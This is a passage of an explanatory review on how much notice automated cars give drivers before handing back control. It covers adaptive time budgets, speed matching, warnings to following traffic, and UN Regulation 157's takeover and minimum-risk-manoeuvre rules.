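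### Giving drivers the right amount of notice

Kexin Liang's review proposes adaptive time budgets, which vary with the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time left for the driver to settle and deal with the situation after taking control. Across the studies with usable figures, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the time budgets that researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels about 310 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds, so it has to detect the problem from that far away.

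Average takeover times are a poor basis for a single fixed time budget, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis (Liang, 2026), cites an analysis of 129 studies in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gave drivers ten seconds on the road. Either may be generous for someone watching the traffic but too short for someone who has to put away a laptop.

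Drivers can get too much notice. If a car requests a takeover long before the driver can see any reason for it, the driver may think it is a false alarm and ignore it. According to the review, takeovers should therefore improve as the time budget grows, then get worse once it becomes unnecessarily long. The right amount also depends on speed. In one study in the review, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, though this was based on how the takeover felt to them.

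Researchers have tested parts of this proposal. One team compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept the collision rate below the limit they had set. Liang's thesis includes a driving-simulator experiment on the buffer and on how drivers prefer to divide their time. According to the review, researchers still need to test systematically how the buffer should change with traffic, mental effort and the driver. The car has to predict the takeover time in advance, so an error in the prediction uses up some of the buffer.

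An adaptive time budget can't help much when a vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, because the car can't warn the driver any earlier. Liang's thesis leaves such emergencies to automated braking and other fallback systems. The proposal is most useful for motorway exits, known roadworks and bad weather that the car can detect well in advance.

Drivers given more notice before a takeover may also slow down less, as they did in the simulated traffic jam. Less slowing could therefore mean the driver was better prepared, which is another reason not to reward slow driving for its own sake.

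The display can help drivers use the advance notice they get. In Sekadakis's simulator experiment, drivers who took over later with the HADRIAN interface also had fewer encounters with a short time to collision. The interface combined several kinds of signal, so the countdown alone may not explain this result. Still, the experiment shows that a slower response can go with a safer takeover.

### Matching speed and warning the traffic behind

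A car could also avoid some unnecessary slowing by adjusting its speed before handing over. If it has been travelling faster than its driver likes, it could slow down gradually during the time budget so the driver doesn't brake as soon as they take control. The matched-speed study by Delmas and colleagues gives this idea some support, but every takeover in it involved a stationary vehicle ahead, and it didn't measure the effect on traffic behind.

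The driver's preferred speed may not suit the road. Someone who usually drives at 140 km/h can't expect an automated car to do the same where the limit is 130, and someone who prefers 90 may hold up other traffic. Matching the driver's speed would reduce the change in speed at the takeover, but the vehicles behind would benefit more if the car matched the surrounding traffic. The car might have to compromise, and no experiment covered here has tested how.

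The drop in speed before the driver presses the accelerator is harder to remove. A car could hold its speed until then, but Regulation 157 doesn't allow the system, once it is off, to switch automatically to another function that keeps controlling speed or steering. The regulation allows some steering assistance to fade out gradually but has no matching provision for speed, so a driver who is slow to find the accelerator will usually lose some speed.

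Cars could also warn the traffic behind. Regulation 157 requires hazard lights when a minimum risk manoeuvre starts, and within five seconds if the car comes to a standstill while waiting for the driver. It doesn't require them for an ordinary takeover request. Using them for every request would alert following drivers early, but if most takeovers involve little change in speed, drivers would soon learn to ignore them. A warning only when the car is losing speed would be more useful, and could cover coasting as well as braking.

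Vehicles in a platoon already exchange data, so one that issues a takeover request could also signal the vehicle behind to drop back. Widening the gap from 0.6 to 1.0 seconds at 100 km/h means adding about 11 metres, which would take 11 seconds if the follower drove 1 m/s slower. That is only slightly longer than many time budgets, so the idea seems practical for planned takeovers. Neither the platoon simulation by Papadimitriou and colleagues nor any of the takeover experiments covered here tested it.

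### What Regulation 157 requires

Regulation 157 requires the car to give the driver "sufficient time" for a safe transition but doesn't set one fixed time budget. When the car must request a takeover depends on the reason. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, it must make the request early enough that it could still stop before the event if the driver did nothing. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

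While the car waits for the driver, it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds and add a vibration or other signal the driver can feel, unless it is already at a standstill. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request. If the car or its automation has a severe fault, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

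Regulation 157 sets four seconds as the deadline for strengthening the takeover warning. Mostafavi and colleagues instead give four seconds as the regulation's minimum transition time, and use it as the default time budget when their system finds no similar past takeover. A driver in a completely unfamiliar situation would therefore get less than half the time that the regulation normally allows before the car starts to stop by itself.

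During the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except in very short bursts to get the driver's attention or during a severe failure. This limit and the ten-second wait can be used to estimate roughly how early a car has to issue a request for a planned event. The table assumes the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance to stop | Total distance | Time to the event at the original speed |
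|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 12.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 13.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 14.5 s |

The regulation allows the car to slow down for safety while it waits for the driver to respond, which can shorten these distances. The car must not stop completely unless the situation requires it, with a narrow exception for warnings at very low speed. A driver who responds late may therefore take over a car that is already moving slower than the traffic.

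Cars may drive themselves at up to 130 km/h only if they can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. Otherwise, the limit is 60 km/h. This is because a car that stops in a motorway lane is a serious danger to faster traffic, while one that can reach the hard shoulder is much less dangerous. Both types may drive themselves only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic.

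These limits apply to the automation. The handover rules don't set a speed for the driver afterwards, or require the car to check that slowing down is safe for the vehicle behind. Ordinary traffic law covers that, as in manual driving.

The transition time and maximum speed have stayed the same since this version of the regulation took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists four later supplements, on matters such as data storage, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. Their summaries include no change to either figure. The United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

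In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. A proposed fifth supplement to Regulation 157, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the draft regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026. It therefore can't take effect before late January 2027, and until then Regulation 157 remains the UN standard for handing control from a Level 3 lane-keeping system to its driver.
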